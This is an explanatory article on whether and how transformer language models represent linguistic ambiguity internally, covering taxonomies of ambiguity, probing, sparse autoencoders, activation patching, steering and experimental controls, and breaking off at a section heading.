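# Internal representations of linguistic ambiguity in transformer language models

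## What ambiguity is and what it would mean to represent it

A word or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning. The word "bank" can mean a company that lends money or the side of a river, and in "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either the man or the woman could have the telescope. Each possible interpretation is called a reading. People resolve most ambiguities from context without noticing them, and ask when the context isn't enough.

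A transformer language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. If it answers an ambiguous question according to only one reading, it can give a confident answer to a question the user didn't mean. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) use "Where is the bank?" to argue that confidence in any one answer should reflect uncertainty about the question. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's outputs by the numbers it computes along the way, can investigate whether anything inside the network corresponds to that uncertainty. The evidence needed to show this depends on what "ambiguity" and "represent" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

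### Kinds of ambiguity

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ambiguity* (2011), Adam Sennet treats ambiguity as a property of signs that have several legitimate interpretations within a language. Five kinds of ambiguity recur in work on language models.

| Kind | What has more than one possibility | Example | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | the meaning of a word | "We finally reached the bank." | the financial institution; the riverside |
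| Syntactic | the grammatical structure | "The girl hit the boy with the book." | she used a book to hit him; the boy had the book |
| Scopal | the order in which words such as "every", "two" or "not" apply | "Every student read two poems." | each student read some two poems; the same two poems for everybody |
| Pragmatic | what the speaker does or implies with the words | "Can you pick me up later?" | a question about ability; a request |
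| Referential | the person or thing that a pronoun stands for | "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney." | Abby upset her; Brittney upset her |

Most of these examples appear in *A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (natural language processing), by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). It lists eleven types for English. It calls unclear pronouns "coreferential" and has no general pragmatic type, but two narrower types cover some pragmatic cases. In an implicative ambiguity, the doubt is about something the speaker implies. "Some gems in this box are fake" normally suggests that others are real, but someone who has checked only a few and found them all fake may mean "some, and perhaps all". In a presuppositional ambiguity, the doubt is about something the speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "Jane left early too" assumes either that somebody else left early or that Jane did something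 else as well. The remaining types involve ellipsis, plurals, idioms, generic statements and the difference between a kind of thing and a single instance of it.

*Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025), a paper on getting models to ask better follow-up questions, notes that there is no widely accepted taxonomy of ambiguity. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) combines several earlier schemes into four broad types: lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. The pragmatic type is the least well defined. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle text, sound and images, uses it to cover irony, indirect requests and reversals of politeness. In a dispute over definite descriptions (phrases such as "the king of France"), the philosophers Saul Kripke and John Searle called the notion of pragmatic ambiguity confused, because a sentence either has two meanings, which makes it ambiguous in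 the ordinary sense, or has one meaning that the speaker uses to convey something further. A pattern of activity that a paper labels "pragmatic ambiguity" may therefore correspond to a more varied set of sentences than one labelled "lexical".

Experimenters need a way to identify ambiguous sentences without first settling the taxonomy of ambiguity. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, use entailment, the relation that holds when the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. They treat a sentence as ambiguous if what it entails depends on how it is read. For example, "The speaker is at the front of the room" entails that the room contains a loudspeaker if "speaker" means the device, but not if it means a person. Their benchmark, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 examples annotated by linguists, and Nikas and colleagues took their sentences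 from it.

A sentence can contain an ambiguous word without being ambiguous. "We reached the river bank" has one reading because "river" is a disambiguating cue, a word or phrase that settles which reading the speaker intends. Grammar also allows ambiguities that readers rarely notice. Sennet's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which on one reading says that the same person is in every accident. Interpretive uncertainty is doubt about which reading the speaker intends. It comes in degrees, and it is close to zero for this sentence, even though the sentence is ambiguous.

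### Vagueness and missing detail

A vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Bald" is vague because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and choosing between senses would not settle these cases, since the word has only one. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two meanings, the animal and the club, each with fairly clear boundaries.

Missing detail is easy to mistake for ambiguity. "I'm visiting my aunt" doesn't specify whether she is a mother's sister or a father's sister, but "aunt" has a single meaning that covers both. Sennet's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tests for such cases. One is to apply and deny the word in the same sentence and see whether the result has to be a contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" sounds awkward but can be true if the speaker is pointing at a riverside, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt"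 is a contradiction whichever side of the family she belongs to. Another test is to use the word once in two senses. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a poor joke because "light" means one thing for colours and another for feathers. Sennet trusts the tests in clear cases but recommends caution in disputed ones. They work less well, for instance, when one sense includes the other, as with "dog", which can mean the species or only its males.

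A question is underspecified when it lacks a detail, such as a time or place, that it needs in order to have one answer. "Who is the prime minister?" has one reading, but it has no single answer until somebody supplies a country and a date. People who work on question answering often call this ambiguity. *Clarifying Ambiguities* describes an earlier scheme, drawn from a dataset of conversational questions, with four types of "ambiguity": unclear pronouns, dependence on time, several possible answers, and an entity that took part in several events. Only the unclear pronouns are plainly ambiguous in the linguist's sense. Nikas and colleagues, who work with sentences that have several readings, say that they leave aside the "vagueness" of open-domain questions, by which they probably mean the same kind of missing detail. Because of this loose usage, a part of a network that responds more strongly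 to "ambiguous" questions than to clear ones may be responding to the absence of a date in questions that have only one reading.

### The parts of a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full architecture, but looking for ambiguity requires only a little of it. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and each number in it a coordinate. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

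Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between positions. In models that generate text, it computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then adds the weighted sum of information from their vectors to the current vector. Later tokens contribute nothing, so in the telescope sentence the vector at "woman" cannot carry any trace of "with the telescope". Whatever the model computes about who had the telescope must appear at those last words or later, and an experimenter who records activity only at "woman" will miss it.

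The feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function g, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream:

x ← x + g(x W_in) W_out

The numbers in g(x W_in) are the MLP neurons. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for them and call the entries of other vectors "units" or "dimensions", but some papers on ambiguity also use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream. The distinction matters because g acts on each MLP neuron separately, which favors aligning a meaningful property with a single neuron during training. In a purely linear part of the network, one could rotate all the axes, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get the same output, so no single axis need mean anything. The residual stream is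 closer to the linear case, although a few of its coordinates are far larger than the rest. Many researchers therefore look for a direction instead of a single coordinate. A direction is a vector across all the coordinates, along which some property varies.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) mentions one that activates on sentences about the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. The term resembles "polysemy", which in linguistics means that a word has several related meanings, but the inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron need not be ambiguous. A neuron that responds to "bank" in every context is only detecting the word. To represent lexical ambiguity, it would have to respond to "bank", "bat" and "duck" wherever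 the sentence leaves their sense open, and not respond to "river bank".

### Three claims about one sentence

Suppose that a model has just processed "The man saw the woman with the telescope". On the instrument reading he looked through it, and on the possession reading she had it. "The model represents the ambiguity" could then mean any of these:

- (a) The model represents the reading that it has settled on.
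- (b) The model represents several readings at once.
- (c) The model represents the fact that there is more than one reading.

We can tell the claims apart by comparing the sentence with two rewrites, each of which adds a disambiguating cue. Suppose a researcher has already found some units that are active for the instrument reading and others that are active for the possession reading.

| Claim | "…the woman with the telescope" | "…the woman through the telescope" | "…the woman who had the telescope" |
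|---|---|---|---|
| (a) one settled reading | either the instrument units or the possession units | instrument units | possession units |
| (b) several readings at once | both sets together, perhaps unequally | mainly instrument units | mainly possession units |
| (c) the fact of ambiguity | a further unit is active | the further unit is quiet | the further unit is quiet |

If the model represents only one reading, the ambiguous sentence produces much the same pattern as one of its clear rewrites. Earlier context can change which rewrite it resembles. After "The woman had brought a telescope", for example, the pattern should resemble the one for the rewrite in which she has the telescope. In either case, the two patterns do not mix, and nothing inside the model marks the sentence as unusual.

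A model represents both readings at once only if both sets of units are active at the same token in the same run. An average over many sentences can mislead, because a model that settled on the instrument reading for half of them and the possession reading for the other half would show both sets active on average. Hanna and Mueller use a similar definition. They count a model as considering several readings when an ambiguous input activates internal features that belong to more than one, and they don't count it as doing so merely because it gives some probability to the continuations of each. This is sensible, since the function that produces the output probabilities gives every word a probability above zero.

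Representing the fact of ambiguity is more abstract. A unit that does so must respond to the telescope sentence but not to either of its unambiguous rewrites. To count as a general ambiguity detector, it must also do the same for "We finally reached the bank" and "Every student read two poems", where the ambiguity has quite different sources. A unit that did this only for phrases with "with" would still be interesting as a detector of one kind of syntactic ambiguity. Hanna and Mueller make a similar distinction between representing an ambiguity and recognising it.

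The claims are compatible. A model could select the instrument reading and still encode that another reading was available. It could also represent both readings in its middle layers and only one in its final layers.

Claims (b) and (c) are hard to separate in practice, because anyone who can detect both readings can infer that the sentence is ambiguous. Suppose the instrument reading's share of the activity, a, is near 1 for the "through" rewrite, near 0 for the "who had" rewrite, and 0.5 for the ambiguous sentence. Then a(1 − a) is 0.25 for the ambiguous sentence and about 0 for the clear ones, so the activity contains information about whether the sentence is ambiguous, although no single unit represents it.

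How easily a researcher can detect ambiguity from the activity depends on the encoding. If the two sets of units share a fixed total of activity, no single cut-off on a separates the middle value from both ends, so a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold, cannot pick out the ambiguous sentence. If both sets are fully active on the ambiguous sentence, their total activity is twice as high as on either rewrite, and the same classifier succeeds even though the model represents only the two readings. A classifier that picks out ambiguous sentences is therefore weak evidence for claim (c) until someone shows that the rest of the network uses the signal.

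### What next-word prediction rewards

Developers train a language model to make the text of a large corpus as probable as possible, one token at a time. When the text so far has several readings, the law of total probability gives the best forecast:

p(next) = Σ p(z) · p(next | z), with the sum running over all readings z

Given the text so far, the weight p(z) is the probability that the writer intends reading z, and p(next | z) is the next-word forecast if z is the intended reading. Interpretive uncertainty is the spread of the weights across readings. It differs from the spread of the next-word forecast. For example, "My lucky number is" has one reading but many likely next words.

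A model that commits to one reading of an ambiguous sentence predicts the next word less well on average than one that weighs both readings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the text is "The man saw the woman with the telescope. She was", and the instrument reading, in which the man had the telescope, has probability 0.7. The next word is "carrying" with probability 0.01 if he had the telescope and 0.10 if she had it. Weighting the two readings gives "carrying" a probability of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037, while a model that commits to the likelier reading assigns it 0.01. The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "carrying", the penalty is 4.6 for the committed model and 3.3 for the mixture. The committed model does slightly better if the word is something else. But if we score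 only whether the next word is "carrying", its average penalty is still higher, about 0.180 against 0.158, and no forecast has a lower average than the mixture.

This pressure also applies to sentences that end up unambiguous, because the model predicts the next token at every position, and the beginning of a sentence is often ambiguous even when the full sentence is not. In "After the woman drank the water", an example from Hanna and Mueller, "the water" may be what she drank or the subject of the next clause.

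Training favours holding several readings at once because a network that computes the sum in the obvious way needs the weights and the separate forecasts in some form. Training does not strictly require this, since it constrains only the output. A network could arrive at 0.037 through associations between words without organising those associations into readings.

The formula does not require a representation of the fact that there are several readings. The sum has the same form whether one reading carries all the weight or ten share it, and no term counts them. A separate signal of ambiguity would improve prediction only where the next words depend on the ambiguity itself, as when a listener asks "Which bank do you mean?" or somebody groans at a pun. Ordinary text contains such reactions, so next-word prediction gives a model some incentive to learn the signal described in claim (c), but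 probably a weak one. Further training on conversations with clarifying questions could strengthen it.

A prompt can also make ambiguity useful for the model to represent. Nikas and colleagues put each sentence in a prompt with a question about whether it was ambiguous, then recorded the model's activity. Because the correct answer depends on ambiguity, the model may compute a signal for this prompt that it would not compute if the same sentence appeared in the middle of a story.

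## How researchers find and test units that respond to ambiguity

A classifier that picks out ambiguous sentences may rely on a signal the model never uses, so researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Suppose that a model responds to ambiguous sentences by asking which reading the speaker means, and responds directly to clear ones. An experiment on a unit inside it (a coordinate, an MLP neuron, a direction or a learned feature) can support any of four claims:

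| Claim | What it means | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | the unit's activation predicts whether a sentence is ambiguous | train a classifier and score it on new sentences |
| Effect on output | changing the activation changes the response | insert the value from another sentence |
| Necessity | without the unit, the model stops asking | remove the unit (ablation) |
| Sufficiency | with the unit switched on, the model asks even after a clear sentence | add the unit's direction (steering) |

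These claims can come apart. If two units carry the same signal, removing either one may change nothing, although the model uses both.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Let h be the residual-stream vector at some layer, usually at the last token of the sentence, and let y be 1 for an ambiguous sentence and 0 for a clear one. A logistic probe computes

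p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w contains one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the sentence is ambiguous. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average over labelled sentences of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Researchers then score the probe on sentences outside the training set, by accuracy or by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random ambiguous sentence gets a higher score than a random clear one, so guessing gives 0.5.

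A high score shows that ambiguity can be decoded at one layer and token, but the probe's weights may be spread over thousands of coordinates. To find out whether a few coordinates are enough, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained sparse probes, which use the same formula but have at most k non-zero weights. Choosing the k coordinates is hard because a vector with 4,096 coordinates contains about 8.4 million pairs, and the number of subsets grows quickly with k. A common shortcut ranks each coordinate by the absolute difference between its average on ambiguous sentences and its average on clear ones, keeps the top few, and retrains the probe on those. Gurnee and colleagues used this ranking as a first filter, then either solved for the best subset exactly, which is feasible only for small k, or repeatedly retrained the probe while dropping the coordinates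 with the smallest weights.

The errors of a one-unit probe also help show what the unit detects. If the unit activates on nearly all ambiguous sentences but also on many clear ones, it may be polysemantic or may track something broader, such as odd phrasing. If it activates almost only on ambiguous sentences but misses many of them, it may detect only one kind of ambiguity.

Gurnee and colleagues probed MLP neurons because they saw little reason for a property to line up with a single coordinate of the residual stream. It would therefore be surprising if a probe on one such coordinate detected ambiguity. If the probe fails, the model may still encode ambiguity along another direction.

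### Difference in means, with a toy example

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for clear sentences from the average for ambiguous ones. With n minimal pairs, this equals the average of the differences within the pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (h_ambiguous − h_clear)

The score for a new sentence is then the dot product h · v. This invented example uses a model with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, recorded at the last word of each of four sentences.

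| Sentence | Type | Words | (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| We reached the bank. | ambiguous | 4 | (2, 3.5) |
| We reached the river bank. | clear | 5 | (1, 3) |
| She saw the bat. | ambiguous | 4 | (2, 1) |
| She saw the baseball bat. | clear | 5 | (1, 1.5) |

The differences within the pairs are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), so their mean is v = (1, 0). The second coordinate cancels because it mostly follows the topic. A cut-off of 1.5 on x₁ classifies all four sentences correctly, which suggests but does not prove that x₁ is an ambiguity coordinate.

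But x₁ might equal 6 minus the number of words. That rule gives 2, 1, 2 and 1, which match the values in the table and therefore produce the same v. Because every clear sentence has an extra word, no analysis of these four activations can distinguish a length coordinate from an ambiguity coordinate. Vocabulary is also a problem, because both clear sentences have a noun directly before the final noun.

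Better sentences would distinguish between the explanations. "We reached the nearest bank" and "She saw the muddy bat" are ambiguous, while "We reached the muddy bank" and "She saw the sleeping bat" are clear. All four have five words, so a length coordinate would have the same value on each and contribute nothing to v. "Muddy" occurs once in each class, so a unit that detects that word would not separate the classes either.

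Agreement between the pairs doesn't show whether v represents ambiguity or length. In the first set of sentences, each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with v, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) evaluates this kind of agreement as a predictor of how reliably a direction steers a model. Agreement helps predict whether v will have a consistent effect, but pairs can agree on a length direction just as easily as on an ambiguity direction.

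### Why a large probe weight can mislead

A probe may put a large weight on a coordinate that contains no information about ambiguity. Let a be 1 for ambiguous sentences and 0 for clear ones, and let n be a nuisance variable, such as topic, that varies independently of a. If x₁ = a + n and x₂ = n, then x₁ − x₂ = a, so the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1). The second coordinate gets as much weight as the first, even though its average is the same in both classes, because subtracting it removes n from x₁. The difference between the class means is (1, 0). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite an analysis of brain imaging for the same point, that weights which detect a signal well do not necessarily show what the signal looks like.

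Even a coordinate that carries the signal may have no effect on the model's output. Suppose the later layers affect the output only through u · h, for some fixed vector u. If u is zero at that coordinate, the coordinate has no effect on the output, however well it predicts ambiguity. Probe training does not use u. The size of a probe weight is also not meaningful without the coordinate's scale, since dividing a coordinate's values by ten requires a weight ten times as large to produce the same prediction.

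Methods that detect a concept equally well can differ in how well they induce it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks at four layers across two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. Difference in means and a linear probe detected the concepts almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. When the researchers added each method's direction to the activations to induce the concept, difference in means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. A probe direction that partly cancels nuisance variables would produce this gap, because adding it also shifts those variables, but the benchmark doesn't establish that this was the cause.

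### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences in means need labelled sentences. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its units from unlabelled activations, and researchers look for ambiguity among them afterwards. The motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs more properties into a vector than the vector has coordinates by giving each property its own direction and using only a few at a time. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations c, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

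c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ cᵢ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of M is a feature direction fᵢ, and there are usually many more features than coordinates. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |cᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so the total loss is lowest when most features are at zero. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Many later SAEs use separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, or enforce sparsity differently, such as by keeping only the k largest activations. With separate matrices, the encoder determines when a feature activates and the decoder determines what it adds to the stream.

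Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a small Pythia model that activated mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". An ambiguity feature would be harder to identify. A researcher can run ambiguous and clear sentences through the model, pass its activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and rank the SAE features by the difference in their average activation between the two groups. This amounts to sparse probing on SAE features. As with other probes, differences in sentence length or vocabulary between the groups can also affect the ranking.

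Alternatively, researchers can search existing descriptions of features, which a language model usually writes after reading the texts that activate each feature most. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that these descriptions are only correlational, because researchers can't tell from a list of texts that activate a feature what would change if the feature were removed.

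### Changing the activations

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one sentence and replaces part of its activations with values saved from a run on another. Cunningham and colleagues patched a set F of features like this:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ) fᵢ, with the sum running over the features in F

where cᵢ comes from the original sentence and c̄ᵢ from the other one. To study ambiguity, the researcher could insert values from "We reached the river bank" while the model processes "We reached the bank", then measure a quantity m, such as the log probability that the response begins with "Which". A fall in m would show that the patched features affect the output.

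Testing one feature at a time takes a separate run for each, which is expensive when an SAE has tens of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a derivative:

change in m ≈ (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ) · ∂m/∂cᵢ

One backward pass gives the derivative for every feature, using the same computation as training. If a feature's activation is 3 on the ambiguous sentence and 1 on the clear one, and the derivative is 0.2, the estimated change is (1 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.4.

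The estimate is exact if m changes in a straight line, but it often doesn't. Suppose that a patch raises a feature's value, c, from 0 to 2 and that m = max(0, c − 1). The true change in m is 1, but the derivative at 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Averaging the derivative over the path from 0 to 2 gives 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct change of 1, but this requires more runs. Attribution patching is best for shortlisting features that researchers can then check by actual patching.

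Ablation removes a unit. For an SAE feature this means subtracting cᵢfᵢ from the activations, and for a unit-length direction v it means

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If the model stops asking for clarification, the unit was necessary for that behaviour in those sentences. However, the model could also fail because ablation gives its later layers an input they never learned to handle. In the toy example, ablating v sets x₁ to 0, a value that none of the four sentences produces. Setting x₁ to its average, 1.5, removes the difference between ambiguous and clear sentences without this problem.

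Ablation can also remove too much. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were consistently polysemantic. Different concepts tended to occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation, and intervening only within the relevant range did less damage to other concepts and to general performance than masking the whole neuron. Therefore, when deleting a whole neuron stops a model from asking clarifying questions, the result is better evidence of the neuron's role in handling ambiguity if the model still answers clear questions as well as before.

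Steering adds a direction to the activations during a run:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1 in the toy example, "We reached the river bank" moves from (1, 3) to (2, 3), which crosses the cut-off. If the model now asks which bank the speaker means, the direction is sufficient for that behaviour at that strength. A direction that raises the probability of "Which" in any context would also pass this test, so researchers also need to check whether the question names sensible alternatives and whether the same vector produces pointless questions in other contexts. Wu and colleagues found that increasing α steadily reduced how well responses followed instructions for every steering method they tested. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists other side effects from earlier work, including less coherent text and strong dependence on the individual prompt.

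### Controls

Random labels show how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model older than current transformers, for parts of speech. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network's slightly higher score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score.

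Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity, the gap between the two scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps a single tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the task was repeated on a model with random weights. The control score must therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe.

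A more serious limitation for ambiguity research is that testing a probe on random labels doesn't reveal confounds. A probe that only detects sentence length would do well on the data in the toy example and badly on random labels, so it would look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference isn't justified when a confound is correlated with the labels.

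*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that addresses this problem. Its probes predict success from a model's hidden states, but success rates also depend on the position of the state. The control shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe can exploit only position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with average AUROC advantages of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Ambiguity researchers could similarly shuffle labels among sentences of equal length.

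It is better still to match the ambiguous and clear sentences for length and vocabulary when writing them. Length remains a problem in work on single coordinates for question ambiguity. Researchers can check for vocabulary differences with a classifier that uses only the word counts of each text. On the *AxBench* data, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914, only slightly below the best probes, so the words alone could account for part of a high probe score on those texts. The choice of clear examples matters for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians may learn to detect people in general if the negative examples are random words, or to detect politics if they are all names of non-politicians. Similarly, a probe trained on puzzling ambiguous sentences and plain clear ones may learn to detect puzzling sentences.

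A random split into training and test sentences isn't enough if the same words or templates appear in both. If "We reached the bank" is in the training set and "They reached the bank" is in the test set, a probe can succeed by recognising "bank". Researchers therefore hold out whole families, such as every sentence about a bank or every sentence built on one template. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, show how a probe can pick up something irrelevant. Their probe for the phrase "living room" used eight sparse autoencoder features, including one whose description concerned materials for scientific experiments. When they changed the language of the test sentences, a probe using only the most relevant feature did slightly better than the probe with all eight.

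For steering and ablation, the usual control is a random vector of the same length. If random vectors change the model's responses as much as v does, the effect isn't specific to v. This test is easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how easy it is by comparing 320 random directions with one that steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model away from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Because vectors of equal length can disturb a model very unequally, they adjusted the strength of every vector until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. None of the random directions matched the anti-sycophancy direction's average effect.

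Their stricter control recalculated the difference-in-means direction after randomly reversing some of the pairs. Four of 320 such directions had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction failed the threshold that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original. The toy example shows how this happens. With differences of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), reversing neither pair gives (1, 0) and reversing both gives (−1, 0), so half of the "random" directions lie on the original line. A failure against this control is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how closely the control directions resemble v.

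A unit that passes these controls may still detect only one kind of ambiguity, so researchers need to test it on the other kinds. It should also not activate on sentences that are merely vague, underspecified or difficult.

### How far to trust SAE features and steering

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes trained on SAE features outperform probes trained on raw activations. They used 113 classification datasets and conditions where a ready-made set of concepts should help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *AxBench* the features did worse at detection. The feature whose description matched the concept had an average AUROC of 0.695, and using labelled examples to choose the feature raised this to 0.917. Much of the problem was therefore in the descriptions,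 so a feature labelled "ambiguity" in a public database needs fresh testing before anyone relies on the label.

*AxBench* scores steering on a scale from 0 to 2 by combining a language model's ratings of fluency, instruction-following and presence of the concept.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Writing the concept into the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
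| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this understates what SAEs can do. They matched features to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, steering came close to the LoRA score but remained below prompting. The result shows that some features have the effects their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence that steering would work for ambiguity, because they began with the best-matching features, whereas an ambiguity researcher begins with a concept for which the SAE may have no feature.

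Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss features that are present in the activations they are trained on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. Unresolved ambiguity is probably uncommon in ordinary text, since context settles most cases, so an SAE could miss an ambiguity feature that the model has, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

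Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, the feature directions were only partly random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so they could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. Even so, the close scores show that a good result on these benchmarks doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features.

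The benchmarks also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. Scores on two measures that ablate the features most associated with a concept could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, and Chanin recommends against using either. The most reliable measure, a form of sparse probing over 113 datasets, was still poor at separating variants of the same type of SAE. A high SAEBench score is therefore a poor reason to trust a particular ambiguity feature.

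Direct interventions give more favourable results for some features. Liu and Deng selected features whose directions pointed towards a coherent group of output words, then compared the effect of ablating each one with that of ablating another feature of matched norm that was active at the same position. In 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model, ablating the selected feature had the larger effect on its associated word. This is partly expected, because they chose the features for pointing towards those words. Their selection method might miss a feature that represents ambiguity, because ambiguity has no obvious output word and such a feature might act mainly through later layers.

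Minimal pairs raise a further difficulty for SAEs, because adding adjectives to a noun can switch off some of the features active at the noun. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using 200 sequences of increasingly detailed phrases. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if features combined simply, the adjective would add features and leave the noun's own features active. Some features at "bank" may therefore switch off in "river bank" merely because another word precedes it. Comparing "river bank" with "nearest bank", which adds a word but leaves both readings open, would help to separate this effect from the loss of a reading.

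## Single coordinates that separate ambiguous from clear questions

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, report that a probe needs very few coordinates to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. In two of their three models, a single coordinate of the residual stream is enough for over 90% accuracy. Changing that coordinate also makes the model decline some questions it would otherwise answer.

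Zhang and colleagues call these coordinates "Ambiguity-Encoding Neurons", although they are residual-stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons. There was therefore little reason to expect any one of them to line up with ambiguity. However, a few residual-stream coordinates stand out from the rest for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, and the one they found in Mistral 7B appears to be among them. If so, the probe may be measuring the question's length.

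### The questions

The experiment uses two datasets. AmbigQA, which Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2020, takes its questions from the earlier Natural Questions dataset. Annotators picked out questions with several plausible interpretations and wrote a clearer version for each. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" SituatedQA, by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2021), contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place. "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" In both datasets, Zhang and colleagues treat the original question as ambiguous and one of its rewrites as clear.

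They look for a feature that indicates whether a question is underspecified or lacks context. "Who was the president in 1989?" has one reading but doesn't specify a country. The All-Star question is closer to a true ambiguity, because "the All-Star game" could refer to games in different sports, but it too is missing a detail. The experiment has no separate sets of lexical or syntactic ambiguities, so it can show at most that a coordinate detects underspecified questions.

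### The probe and its most important coordinates

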